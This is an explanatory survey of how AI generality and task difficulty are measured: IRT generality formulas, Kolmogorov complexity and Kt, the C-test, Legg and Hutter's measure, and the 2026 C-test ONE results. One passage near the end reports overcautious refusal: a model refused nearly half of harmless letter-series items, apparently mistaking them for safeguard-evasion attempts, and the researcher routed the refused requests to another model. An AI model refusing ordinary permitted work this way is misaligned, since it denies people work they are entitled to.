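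An agent that is perfect up to level 2 has the same generality as one that is perfect up to level 5, though it is far less able. For a logistic curve whose midpoint is well above zero difficulty, the variance integrated over all difficulties is $1/a$, so generality is the slope $a$. Generality plays the same role for an agent as discrimination does for an item.

However, the formula also counts an agent as perfectly general if it fails every easy item and solves every hard one, because its variance is zero at each difficulty level. This doesn't match the description in the journal version, *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), where an agent is general if it is "consistently good at easy problems and bad at difficult ones".

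An agent with a higher success rate does not always have a more orderly pattern of failures. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) plots results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition for AI agents, on grids with a different difficulty feature on each axis. An agent called Juohmaru succeeded on 54% of the tests and failed mostly on the hardest. Another agent, y-yang, succeeded on 70%, but its failures ran diagonally across the grid.

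Generality in this sense also differs from *g*, psychologists' general factor of intelligence. The strength of *g* is a property of a population, and a person can have a high *g* score and still fail consistently at one kind of task. Hernández-Orallo considers a population in which each agent solves every item up to its own difficulty limit and none beyond it, and in which limits and item difficulties follow the same normal distribution. Results on different items then have an average correlation of about 0.47, and if the examiner groups the items into tests at random, the correlations between tests can exceed 0.99. General agents therefore produce a strong *g*. But a strong *g* does not imply that the agents are general, because agents whose success rates differ but do not fall with difficulty can also produce one.

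Other researchers use "generality" to mean breadth alone. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's generality in five levels by the number and diversity of tasks it masters. Unlike the formula above, this grading requires a list of domains.

### Generality in two video-game benchmarks

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo measured generality on two collections of games. For 49 Atari 2600 games, they gathered published results for about 40 learning techniques and counted a score at or above the human level as a success. The second collection came from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), in which 23 programs played 49 games. Each game had five levels, and each program played every level five times, for a total of 28,175 trials. A program succeeded on a level if it won at least as often as it lost.

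They removed games on which every agent had the same result, because a two-parameter IRT model cannot estimate their difficulty. This left 41 Atari games and 154 GVGAI levels. They then fitted the model, dropped the few items with negative discrimination and grouped the rest by estimated difficulty. The agents' fitted curves differ only in position, which gives all agents practically the same generality. The study therefore used the slope of each agent's curve of observed success rates as a stand-in for generality, and compared it with *regularity*, which is 1 divided by the variance of an agent's scores over all games regardless of difficulty.

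| Correlation between | Atari | GVGAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ability and generality | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| Ability and regularity | −0.68 | −0.84 |
| Generality and regularity | 0.62 | 0.40 |

The more capable agents had more uneven scores overall but were not clearly less general. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo conclude that progress on these benchmarks has not significantly reduced generality. They also find that the results fit what is known about the agents' methods. AIJim, a variant of a widely used tree-search method, had high generality. NovTea, a planning program tuned specifically for the competition, had medium to low generality despite its high regularity.

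The Atari result is weak evidence because each point on a curve is based on only about ten games. The difficulties also came from the same agents' results, so adding or removing agents could change every agent's generality.

### Separating generality from capability

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues revised the definition in 2021 so that it needs only one agent's curve and a measure of difficulty. Capability $\Psi_j$ is the area under the curve. They then compute

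$$M_j=\int_0^\infty h\,\psi_j(h)\,dh,\qquad S_j=\sqrt{2M_j-\Psi_j^2}$$

and define generality as $1/S_j$, where $S_j$ is the *spread*. If an agent solves everything up to $\Psi_j$ and nothing above, $M_j$ is $\Psi_j^2/2$ and the spread is zero. Moving successes from easy items to harder ones, with the area unchanged, raises $M_j$ and so the spread. This closes the gap in the earlier formula, since an agent that solves only the hard items now gets the lowest generality possible. Agent A has an area of 6.5, an $M$ of 24.25 and a spread of 2.5, so its generality is 0.4.

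They converted generality to a range from −1 to 1 to compare tests with different scales. A value of 0 means that success does not depend on difficulty, and a negative value means that the agent does better on harder items. They applied this measure to people, other animals and AI systems, and the table gives eight of their results.

| Test | Agents | Source of difficulty | Mean generality | Correlation with capability |
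|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Complexity of the series | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | Humans, macaques, 6 neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Flower classification | 419 classifiers | Similar flowers of other species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
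| Atari games | 23 AI systems, one human reference | Share of agents below the human score | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| GVGAI games | 23 AI systems | Ranks of the agents' results | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Ranks of the agents' results | 0.74 | 0.13 |

A group's mean depends on both the agents and how well the difficulty scale predicts their results, so the means do not show that Atari programs are more general than rats. In the last three rows, difficulty comes from the group's own results. Items that many agents failed therefore count as hard, which is partly why the agents look orderly.

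The maze results show most clearly that generality is not *g*. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in the 496 people's results, so there was no dominant general factor. Some individuals were nevertheless very general. About 13% had negative values.

The last column is relevant to Spearman's law of diminishing returns, the hypothesis that *g* matters less among more able people. If generality followed this law, it would fall as capability rose. Only the flower classifiers show this, and a different measure of difficulty for the same flowers gives a correlation of 0.11. The 0.92 for object recognition comes from only eight groups and a narrow range of difficulties, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the set-up alone may have caused it.

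They think the main advantage for AI is that the measures don't depend on the population of agents. Anyone can add many copies of one narrow program to a table of results, which may change the *g* factor or the IRT estimates so much that the other agents look like the specialists. If difficulty comes from the items themselves, the copies do not affect any other agent's capability or generality.

### A narrow agent

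Suppose a test has ten difficulty levels, each with equal numbers of ten kinds of item. Agent N solves every item of one kind and no others. Agent E solves every item at level 1 and none above it. The table compares them with agent B, which solves everything up to level 6, and includes a third version of generality from Dhar and colleagues.

| | Agent N | Agent E | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items solved | 10% | 10% | 60% |
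| Hardest level with any success | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Area | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Generality, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo | 1.1 | infinite | infinite |
| Generality, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | 0.33 | infinite | infinite |
| Generality, Dhar and colleagues | 0.35 | 3.5 | 0.24 |

N ranks first of the three by the hardest item it can solve. N and E have the same total and the same area, but the first two versions of generality distinguish them. The version from Dhar and colleagues ranks N above B, which is clearly wrong. They describe it as following the 2021 definition, but they measure how far an agent's successes lie from the average difficulty of those successes. For an agent that solves everything up to some limit, that distance grows with the limit, so a more able agent counts as less general.

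Real programs resemble N. Two of the programs in the letter-series study looked only for arithmetic progressions. They reached capabilities between 11 and 12, and one, repdiff, had a higher capability than a person whose curve the paper plots beside it. Both were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult arithmetic progressions but failed simple series of other types. Programs that gave the same letter for every answer usually had low generality too, except for the one that always answered "a", which was correct for a few easy series.

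Generality still depends on which items the test contains. If the kind of item N can solve makes up a share $c$ of every level, N's spread is $10\sqrt{c(1-c)}$. At a share of 60%, N has the same area as B and succeeds more than half the time even at level 10, but its spread of 4.9 still classes it as narrow. If the test contains only that kind of item, the spread is zero and N counts as perfectly general.

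## Difficulty as the complexity of the simplest solution

Measuring an agent's capability and generality requires knowing how difficult each item is, but a difficulty inferred from test results depends on which agents took the test. Algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science, offers a way to compute difficulty without testing any agents. It measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. An item is then difficult if even its simplest solution requires a program that is long or takes a long time to run.

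### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols $x$ is

$$K_U(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p):U(p)=x\}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits and $U$ is a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any procedure that any other computer can. Most programming languages count as universal machines. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, in *Measuring universal intelligence*, use the string 1010101010101010 as an example. A short program can print "10" eight times, and it would need only a few more bits to print it eight thousand times. A string of coin tosses usually has no such pattern, so its shortest program has to list the tosses.

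A string's complexity depends on the machine, since a pattern that takes one instruction on one machine may take several on another. But a universal machine can run an interpreter for any other, so a string's complexities on two universal machines never differ by more than a constant, roughly the length of the interpreter. This constant hardly matters for a string of a million symbols, but it can exceed the complexity of a ten-letter series.

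Kolmogorov complexity has two faults as a measure of difficulty. Nobody can compute it in general, because there is no general way to tell whether a short program that is still running will eventually stop and print the string. It also ignores running time. A fairly short program could find the best first move in chess by playing out every possible game, yet the move is not easy to find. *Kt*, a measure from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, deals with both faults by adding the logarithm of the number of steps $\tau(p)$ that the program takes:

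$$Kt_U(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p)+\log_2\tau(p):U(p)=x\}$$

Doubling the running time adds one bit to Kt. Time is measured in computation steps, not seconds, so a faster computer does not make an item easier. Kt is also computable, though often only with a great deal of computation. Suppose a program that writes the string out in full gives a value of 40. A program that is longer than 40 bits, or still running after $2^{40}$ steps, cannot give a lower value, so only finitely many programs need checking, each for a limited time.

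### Why Kt measures the effort of finding a solution

The sum of program length and log running time comes from *Levin search*, a method of looking for a program that produces a required output when one knows nothing else about the problem. In each phase $k=1,2,\dots$, the search runs every program of length $\ell\le k$ for $2^{k-\ell}$ steps and checks the output, so shorter programs get more time. A program of length $\ell$ that needs $\tau$ steps finishes once $2^{k-\ell}$ reaches $\tau$, which happens in phase $\ell+\log_2\tau$, rounded up. The search therefore succeeds in the phase whose number is the Kt of the output.

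If no program is the beginning of another, the values of $2^{-\ell}$ over all programs add up to at most 1, so phase $k$ takes at most $2^k$ steps, and all the phases up to $k$ together take fewer than $2^{k+1}$. If the best program has 10 bits and runs for 32 steps, Kt is 15 and the search ends after at most 65,535 steps. If it had 16 bits and the same running time, the limit would be about 64 times as high. Kt is thus the base-2 logarithm of the search effort, to within about one bit.

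Hernández-Orallo describes Kt as an upper bound on difficulty, since a solver may already know something that helps with the problem. In his paper on Spearman's law, he gives the example of a number series built on the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. This series mostly tests whether people have seen those numbers before, because no one expects them to discover the rule from basic arithmetic during the test.

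*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* extends the idea to tasks of any kind. It defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find a good way of doing the task, including the steps spent on failed attempts and on checking. This differs from the effort of carrying out the solution, just as inventing a method for sorting letters differs from using it to sort a particular string. A single instance, such as sorting "gabcdef", has no clear difficulty in this sense, because a program could contain the answer.

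Checking that a method works can also take a large part of the effort. Talon, a bottlenose dolphin, repeatedly chose between two boards and got a reward for picking the one with fewer dots. Random choices are right half the time, so a few correct ones don't show that the animal has found a method that works. For such tasks, *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* adds a term to Kt for the number of repetitions needed to be reasonably confident in the method.

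### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test in 1998 (the C stands for comprehension). It was the first working intelligence test based on algorithmic information theory. It looks like the letter series in an IQ test, but its items come from programs for a very simple universal machine, and each item's difficulty is the Kt of its series, found by going through the possible programs. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, reprints three items:

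| Difficulty | Series | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, ... | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, ... | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, ... | d |

The series at level 9 moves forward three letters at a time. The one at level 12 alternates between a series that moves back one letter at a time (a, z, y, x) and one that moves forward two (a, c, e, g). A program that prints only the answer "m" would be very short, but it would not count, because a valid program must also produce the letters already shown.

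Any finite series has endlessly many possible continuations, so the designers needed a reason to call one of them correct. They admitted a series only if no program of similar complexity fits the letters shown and continues differently. Hernández-Orallo gives two examples. The series a, b, c, a is acceptable because every short program that fits it continues with b. The series a, b, b, c, c is unacceptable because the next letter is c if the rule is "the $n$th letter $n$ times", but d if the rule is "one a, then every letter twice". Showing one more letter would eliminate one of these rules. The pattern also has to explain every letter, without exceptions.

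According to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, these restrictions reduce the influence of the reference machine without removing it. In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues returned to problems of increasing complexity to test AI models, but without these restrictions. Hernández-Orallo objects that the test's series need not have a single simplest continuation, so a model's answer may differ from the expected one and still be just as reasonable.

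The score on the C-test adds up the success rates at each level. If $\psi_j(h)$ is agent $j$'s success rate on $N$ series of difficulty $h$, chosen at random with equal probability, the score is

$$I_j=\sum_{h=1}^{H}h^{s}\,\psi_j(h)$$

where $H$ is the highest level and the examiner chooses the exponent $s$. If $s$ is 0, every level counts equally and the score is the area under the agent characteristic curve. A positive $s$ gives harder levels more weight, and this can matter. An agent that solves everything up to level 6 and an agent that solves 60% of the items at each of ten levels both score 6 when $s$ is 0. When $s$ is 1 they score 21 and 33.

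Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado gave the test to people. Success fell as difficulty rose, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report a high correlation with the same people's results on an ordinary IQ test. Hernández-Orallo calls these results preliminary and adds that success was rare at the hardest level, and that neither the easiest nor the hardest level distinguished well between people. The fall in success is the more interesting result, because the difficulties were computed without any data about people. The correlation with IQ is less surprising, since many IQ tests also contain letter series.

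The designers also intended C-tests for machines. However, a short program by Sanghi and Dowe scored 96 on IQ tests, which showed how well a specialised program could do on items of this kind. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that C-tests could measure at most part of intelligence.

Calculating the difficulties also took a lot of computation. Hernández-Orallo quotes Shane Legg and Joel Veness, who wrote that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running over two trillion programs. If each further symbol multiplies that number by the same factor, the factor is more than six, and 20 symbols would take over ten thousand times as many runs. Hernández-Orallo replies that test designers do this work only once, before anyone sits the test, and that psychometricians also put most of their effort into finding good items and discarding doubtful ones. That is a fair answer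 for short series, but not for items whose simplest solution is too long to find by exhaustive search. In his 2026 test, a language model proposes short candidate programs, so the search doesn't have to cover every possible program.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter applied the same theory to tasks in which an agent acts and receives observations and rewards. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they started from experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted the essential features and turned them into a formula for arbitrary machines:

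$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V(\pi,\mu)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ ranges over all computable environments, $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, and $V(\pi,\mu)$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, which is at most 1.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment in which a robot has three buttons and a ball appears at random in one of three cells. The robot earns a reward for pressing the button that matches the ball's cell, and the possible reward halves each time. A robot that always presses the matching button collects a total of 1, while one that always presses the same button can expect a total of one third.

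The sum has infinitely many terms, so the environments cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each additional bit in its shortest description. The definition covers any agent, so theorists can use it to compare even agents that no computer can fully run, such as AIXI, an ideal agent that would get the best score. It is impractical as a test because it requires the complexities of infinitely many environments, and no algorithm can compute complexity in general.

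### What the weights do

The weights heavily favour simple environments. An environment with a complexity of one bit would make up half of a random sample. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the sixteen or so environments with a complexity of four bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight. Many of these would be useless for a test, such as those that always return the same observation and reward. Under these weights, an agent that does well in complex environments but badly in simple ones would get a low score.

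How strongly the simplest environments dominate depends on how programs are encoded as bits. Hernández-Orallo shows this by adding up the weights of all the environments with the same complexity. Suppose programs consist of four-bit characters, one of which marks the end, and each program describes a different environment. Then one program has 4 bits, 15 have 8 bits and 225 have 12 bits. The total weights at these lengths are 0.0625, 0.0586 and 0.0549, so each additional character lowers the total by only one sixteenth. The 95% figure therefore depends on the encoding. But under any encoding, the total weight at each level of complexity still has to shrink towards zero as complexity increases, or the sum over all levels would be infinite.

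The reference machine has an even larger effect. If an environment takes 1,000 bits to describe on one machine and 990 on another, its complexity differs by only 1%, but its weight is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times larger on the second machine. The guarantee that machines agree on complexity up to a constant therefore barely constrains the weights. A machine with short commands for number series would give number series a large share of the total, which would benefit agent A from the invented example. Hernández-Orallo calls the formula a "metadefinition" because a suitable choice of machine can turn it into virtually any measure of performance.

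Bill Hibbard proposed leaving out all environments below some minimum complexity, which also makes the choice of machine less important. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe answered that it is unclear where to set the minimum and that agents of low ability would have nothing left to succeed at.

They also argue that a simple environment is always easy, but a complex one may be easy too. In one example, the environment behaves without any pattern for 1,000 rounds and then repeats those rounds forever. Its description is long, but an agent with a good memory only has to remember what happened. In another, a complicated region opens only after one particular sequence of $n$ binary choices. With $n=20$, an agent that acts at random has less than one chance in a million of ever seeing it.

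### Splitting an average by difficulty

Many saw Legg and Hutter's formula as the natural extension of the C-test from series to environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe themselves called the C-test a precursor of it. In 2015 Hernández-Orallo rejected this view and proposed an extension that keeps what he now saw as the C-test's main idea, which is to add up results by difficulty.

He starts from an ordinary average. Let $p(\mu)$ be the probability of task $\mu$ and $R(\pi,\mu)$ the agent's expected result on it, between 0 and 1. If every task has a difficulty, one can first pick a level $h$ with probability $p(h)$ and then a task from that level with probability $p(\mu\mid h)$:

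$$\sum_{\mu}p(\mu)\,R(\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h}p(h)\sum_{\mu\text{ at level }h}p(\mu\mid h)\,R(\pi,\mu)$$

The two sides are equal for any measure of difficulty. The right-hand side is useful because it separates the height of the agent characteristic curve at level $h$, given by the inner sum, from the weight of that level, $p(h)$. In the first section's example, doubling the number of easy items raised agent B's total because it changed $p(h)$, while B's curve stayed the same.

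An examiner can therefore keep the inner sum and replace $p(h)$ with 1 at every level, which gives the area under the curve. An agent that solves everything up to level 20 then scores twice as much as one that solves everything up to level 10. Hernández-Orallo finds this closer to intuition than a measure in which the easiest levels count most. However, with infinitely many levels, the area could be infinite, depending on the definition of difficulty.

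### The complexity of the policy

In the C-test, the program that generates a series is also the solution, because someone who has found it can continue the series. In tasks with actions and rewards, the solution is a *policy*, a program that chooses the agent's actions, and it can be much simpler than the environment. A large maze may take thousands of bits to describe, but if all its walls connect to the outer wall, an agent can get out by keeping one hand on the wall. A policy seldom needs to be much more complex than the environment, since it could contain a description of the environment and simulate it to find which actions bring reward.

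For this reason, Hernández-Orallo measures difficulty by the length of the shortest policy that solves the task. Because results vary between 0 and 1, he has to define what counts as solving it. He considers requiring the best possible result, but then a small inefficiency would disqualify an excellent agent, and the measure would reflect how hard the task is to do perfectly. In the longer version of the paper, he also tries dividing each policy's length by its result and taking the lowest ratio. In his example, a policy of length 1 gets 0.42 and one of length 2 gets 0.78. The ratios are 2.38 and 2.56, so the policy with the worse result would set the difficulty.

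He settles on a tolerance $\epsilon$. A policy is *acceptable* for a task if its expected result is at least $1-\epsilon$, and the difficulty of the task is

$$d(\mu)=\min_{\pi}\{\ell(\pi):R(\pi,\mu)\ge 1-\epsilon\}$$

The condition applies to the expected result, so an acceptable policy can still fail sometimes. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the shortest policy with an expected result of at least 0.9 is 12 bits long, the difficulty is 12. Difficulty is lowest for tasks that go well whatever the agent does, and infinite for tasks that always go badly. Hernández-Orallo's *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) also defines an unsolvable task as one with infinite difficulty.

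### Why the area is finite

With this definition, an agent scores zero on every task whose difficulty is greater than the agent's own length. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose agent $\pi$ has length $\ell(\pi)$ and a task has difficulty $d(\mu)>\ell(\pi)$.
2. If $\pi$ were acceptable for the task, it would be one of the policies over which the definition takes the minimum, so the difficulty could be at most $\ell(\pi)$.
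3. This contradicts the assumption, so $\pi$ is not acceptable, and the task adds nothing to its score.

The curve of an 80-bit agent is therefore zero above difficulty 80. If the levels are whole numbers starting at 1, the area under the curve is at most 80, so it is finite without weighting by difficulty. The proof depends on counting only acceptable results, because otherwise an agent could earn a little credit at every level, as a guesser does on a multiple-choice test.

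The proof also holds for a variant in which Hernández-Orallo considers all acceptable policies, not just the shortest, so a task with many short solutions counts as easier than a task with only one.

The result also bears on whether a single policy could be acceptable for all solvable tasks, a question from *The Measure of All Minds*. If difficulty depends only on length and there are solvable tasks of every difficulty, no finite policy can be acceptable for all of them.

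In practice, the limit is far too high to matter for large AI systems. A language model with seven billion parameters of 16 bits each is a program of more than 110 billion bits. Hernández-Orallo thinks a maximum difficulty of 200 would be more than enough for a test, because searching through policies of 200 bits without prior knowledge is extremely hard.

### What changes with running time

Length alone is a poor measure of search effort, for the same reason that Kolmogorov complexity was. Levin search is a short program that will eventually find any existing solution if the task lets an agent check its attempts, doesn't punish failures and has no time limit. The difficulty of every such task would then be at most the length of Levin search.

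Hernández-Orallo therefore also considers a difficulty that adds the logarithm of the expected number of steps $S$, as Kt does:

$$d(\mu)=\min_{\pi}\{\ell(\pi)+\log_2 S(\pi,\mu):R(\pi,\mu)\ge 1-\epsilon\}$$

The proof now fails because a short policy can be acceptable for increasingly difficult tasks by taking more steps, since steps count toward difficulty. The policy's curve may never reach zero, and the area under it can be infinite.

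A limit on the number of steps restores the guarantee. If the test allows about a million steps ($2^{20}$), an agent of 80 bits scores zero above difficulty 100. Without a limit, the examiner has to give harder levels gradually less weight, or choose a range of levels and ignore the rest. So if the examiner uses the definition that better reflects the effort of finding a solution, they must also choose either a time limit or weights for the levels. Those weights apply to levels of difficulty, not subject areas.

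### Choosing tasks within a level

The examiner also has to decide how often each task appears. This was simple in the C-test, because each level had a finite number of series, which could all be equally likely. But infinitely many interactive tasks may share a difficulty, since one policy can be acceptable in infinitely many environments. Hernández-Orallo compares three procedures.

| Procedure | What the examiner chooses, in order |
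|---|---|
| By task | A task, with simple tasks more likely |
| By difficulty | A level, then a task from that level, with simple tasks more likely |
| By solution | A level, then a policy of that length, then a task that the policy solves, with simple tasks more likely |

Legg and Hutter choose tasks directly, favouring simple ones. If the examiner chooses a difficulty level first, that preference applies only within the level. At a high level, the most likely tasks have short descriptions but are hard to solve, like a difficult game with few rules. Trivial and hopeless tasks fall at the two ends of the scale, where the examiner can leave them out. The reference machine still affects which tasks are likely within each level.

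Choosing by solution gives every policy of the same length an equal chance, however many tasks it solves. Suppose one difficulty level has 100 tasks and only two policies that solve any of them. Following walls solves 99 mazes, and remembering which door was open solves the one remaining task. An agent that can only follow walls gets 99% at this level if the examiner chooses by difficulty, but 50% if by solution. Adding another hundred mazes of the same kind would raise the first score slightly and leave the second unchanged.

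In 2015 Hernández-Orallo preferred to choose tasks by difficulty, which he considered simpler and closer to the C-test. He thought the extra step of choosing a policy was worthwhile only if test designers generate policies and environments together and check which policy solves which task.

### Policy-general intelligence

Hernández-Orallo later used the term *policy-general intelligence* for a measure that combines an agent's results over a range of difficulties, with all solutions at the same level equally likely. He presents it as a way to reconcile two opposing views of whether general intelligence is possible.

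One view rests on the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that no method does better on average than any other if every possible outcome of a problem is equally likely. After a, d, g, j, for example, m would be no more likely than any other letter, and every way of guessing would be right one time in 26. Under this assumption, the idea of general intelligence makes no sense. The opposing view, taken by Legg and Hutter, treats problems as the output of programs and assumes that simpler problems are more likely. Some agents can then be better than others in general, but the result depends heavily on a few simple tasks and on the reference machine.

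Policy-general intelligence assumes that solutions, instead of outcomes, are equally likely. It does not treat every continuation of a, d, g, j as equally likely, because a continuation without a pattern needs a longer program, which puts it at a higher level. Simple solutions don't dominate either, since they affect only the levels at which they occur. To score well, an agent has to master many different solutions at each level, and it gets little credit for a single trick even if that trick solves a great many tasks.

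The number of different solutions at a difficulty level still depends on the programming language. If a language has many distinct short programs that solve route planning tasks but only a few that solve number series, route planning makes up a larger share of the level. A later section examines whether this amounts to a domain weight.

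## A test whose difficulty is computed in advance: C-test ONE

The original C-test used a reference machine so simple that its items could only be short letter patterns. In October 2026 Hernández-Orallo published a successor, C-test ONE, which uses a small language model as the reference machine. Its programs are prompts in plain English, so a series can draw on the days of the week or the chemical elements as well as arithmetic. The aim is to grade items by difficulty before any person or AI system has solved them.

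### A language model as the reference machine

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, after assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Given the prompt "the weekdays backwards", the model can reason in writing and then output the series, with the prompt serving as the program and the written reasoning as working memory. Hernández-Orallo always takes the most probable token so that the same prompt gives the same output. His main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, compressed to fit on one modest graphics card.

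The number of tokens is a poor measure of a prompt's length. With a vocabulary of about 100,000, each token would count for 17 bits, however predictable it was. The cost of a prompt $p$ after a text $x$ instead depends on the model's own probabilities:

$$c(p\mid x)=-\sum_i\log_2 P(p_i\mid x,p_1,\dots,p_{i-1})$$

A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that a method called arithmetic coding can use a model's predictions to store a text in almost exactly the total number of bits for its tokens. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which scores language models by the same quantity, notes that this total excludes the space needed to store the model's parameters. What the model has already learned therefore adds nothing to the total, so a text can refer to "the chemical elements" in a few words, though listing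 them would take far more.

The difficulty of continuing the visible terms $x$ with the correct terms $y$ is a conditional version of Levin's Kt:

$$Kt(y\mid x)=\min_p\{c(p\mid x)+\log_2\tau(p,x): M(p,x)=y\}$$

Here $M(p,x)$ is the model's final answer when it gets both the prompt and the visible terms, and $\tau$ is the number of tokens it writes. The measure is conditional because the examinee also sees the terms. The model can continue 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 without a prompt, so only the logarithm of $\tau$ remains.

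As before, the result is the logarithm of the search effort. The search now means drawing prompts from the model at random, and finding a prompt with a probability of 2^-30, or 30 bits, takes about a billion tries.

### One series from start to finish

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a cheap commercial model, writes the items. Each prompt gives it a theme, a number of lists to recall and a number of operations to apply to them. For example, it was given the theme of Michelin stars with three lists and no operations, and it wrote a series that rotates through the star tiers, the basic tastes and the days of the week: 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday, and so on. To validate the item, Gemini followed the rule again several times without seeing the earlier output, and the runs agreed.

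The item then had to pass the original C-test's check for rival continuations. An item that passes is called *unquestionable*. Gemini wrote shorter versions of the rule, along with rival rules, and Qwen3-14B supplied their lengths in bits. The shortest version of the true rule is 131.5 bits long. A rival counts against the item if it is at most 20.6 bits longer than that, which is the length of the shortest "except" clause. With a wider margin, the true rule plus an exception would count as a rival to every item.

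When only five terms are visible, a rule that repeats them forever takes 138.9 bits to encode, which is too close to the intended rule's length. With 13 visible terms, the shortest rival takes 165.0 bits, so the item passes. At this stage, the model computes each rule's encoding length without the series as input. Otherwise it could encode a copy of the visible terms in very few bits, and the repeating rule would disqualify every item at any length.

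Certifying the item required Qwen3-14B to continue it correctly for 20 more terms, given some hint or rule. Four attempts went as follows.

| Hint | Cost in bits | Tokens written | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,820 | Failed |
| "basic tastes" | 30.8 | 3,723 | Failed |
| "5 basic tastes" | 31.6 | 1,184 | 20 correct terms |
| "The 5 basic tastes" | 39.5 | 3,136 | 20 correct terms |

The 13 visible terms contain only four tastes. Without the number, Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet" where "umami" belongs. The difficulty is 31.6 + log₂(1,184) = 41.8 bits. This is an upper bound because the search doesn't try every possible hint.

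Twelve language models received the same 13 terms and had three attempts each at predicting the next five. An attempt counted as correct only if all five terms were right. Fourteen of the 36 attempts were correct, and the most common wrong answer cycled through four tastes.

That answer casts doubt on whether the item is unquestionable. The 131.5-bit rule specifies only "basic tastes", which Gemini took to mean five. Qwen3-14B, given the same two words as a hint, continued with four. If Qwen3-14B had been used to run the rules as well as to measure them in bits, the true rule might have produced a competing answer.

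Hernández-Orallo later found that three certified items had a simpler reading than the intended one. In one, the words of "Mary had a little lamb" repeat after "lamb", but the examinees sensibly continued the rhyme. He kept all three items in the results.

### Results

Gemini generated 151 items, of which 107 were valid. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 71 were unquestionable and 51 of those were certified. The examinees ranged from the small open models OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

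For all examinees together, the rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67). For individual examinees, it ranged from −0.37 to −0.75 and was weakest for the two small models, which failed almost everything.

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
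| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

Nobody's test results went into the difficulties, so this steady fall is the test's best result.

An examinee's ability is the midpoint of a logistic curve fitted to its results. The midpoint is about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol, 140 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and under 10 for the two small models. Ten of the twelve examinees also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that the research group Epoch AI computes by applying item response theory to results from many benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.76.

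However, the agreement with Epoch's index is little evidence for the difficulty scale. The plain percentage of correct answers on the 71 unquestionable items puts the twelve models in almost the same order as their abilities in bits, so it would agree with the index about as well. Unlike the percentage, the scale also predicts which items the models will fail.

Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of 213 attempts, perhaps because cryptic series look like attempts to get around its safeguards. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused requests to another model, which seems to have written about two fifths of the answers attributed to Fable. The overall correlation is still −0.79 if he leaves out the Claude models' remaining non-answers instead of counting them as failures.

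### Simpler measures do nearly as well

Much of the forecast is available without computing Kt. These are the pooled correlations with success for the same 51 items.

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Conditional Kt | −0.79 |
| Conditional cost, without time | −0.78 |
| Cost of the whole rule, without seeing the series | −0.69 |
| Cost of the visible terms | −0.68 |
| Number of characters in Gemini's original rule | −0.68 |
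| Number of tokens written | −0.65 |
| Number of operations requested from Gemini | −0.60 |

Resampling the items shows no significant difference in performance between Kt and any of the other measures in bits. Only the number of tokens, used alone, does significantly worse.

Time matters so little because it enters the scale as a logarithm, which grows slowly. The largest budget, 12,000 tokens, adds at most 13.6 bits to a scale that runs to 380, and a million tokens would add only 20. Hernández-Orallo agrees that dropping time would be justified for these items, but he keeps it for theoretical reasons and because he expects it to matter more in tasks where an agent acts for a long time on a short instruction. He cites *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025), which uses Levin search to define a notion of time for general problem solvers.

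The result for length is more awkward, because anyone can count characters. He replies that length predicts difficulty only after the pipeline has removed the bad items, and that it does so less well for hard items. Among items above 101 bits, Kt correlates at −0.48 with the success of the six strongest examinees, and length at −0.31. With another reference machine, Phi-4-reasoning, the pooled correlations are −0.72 for Kt and −0.36 for length.

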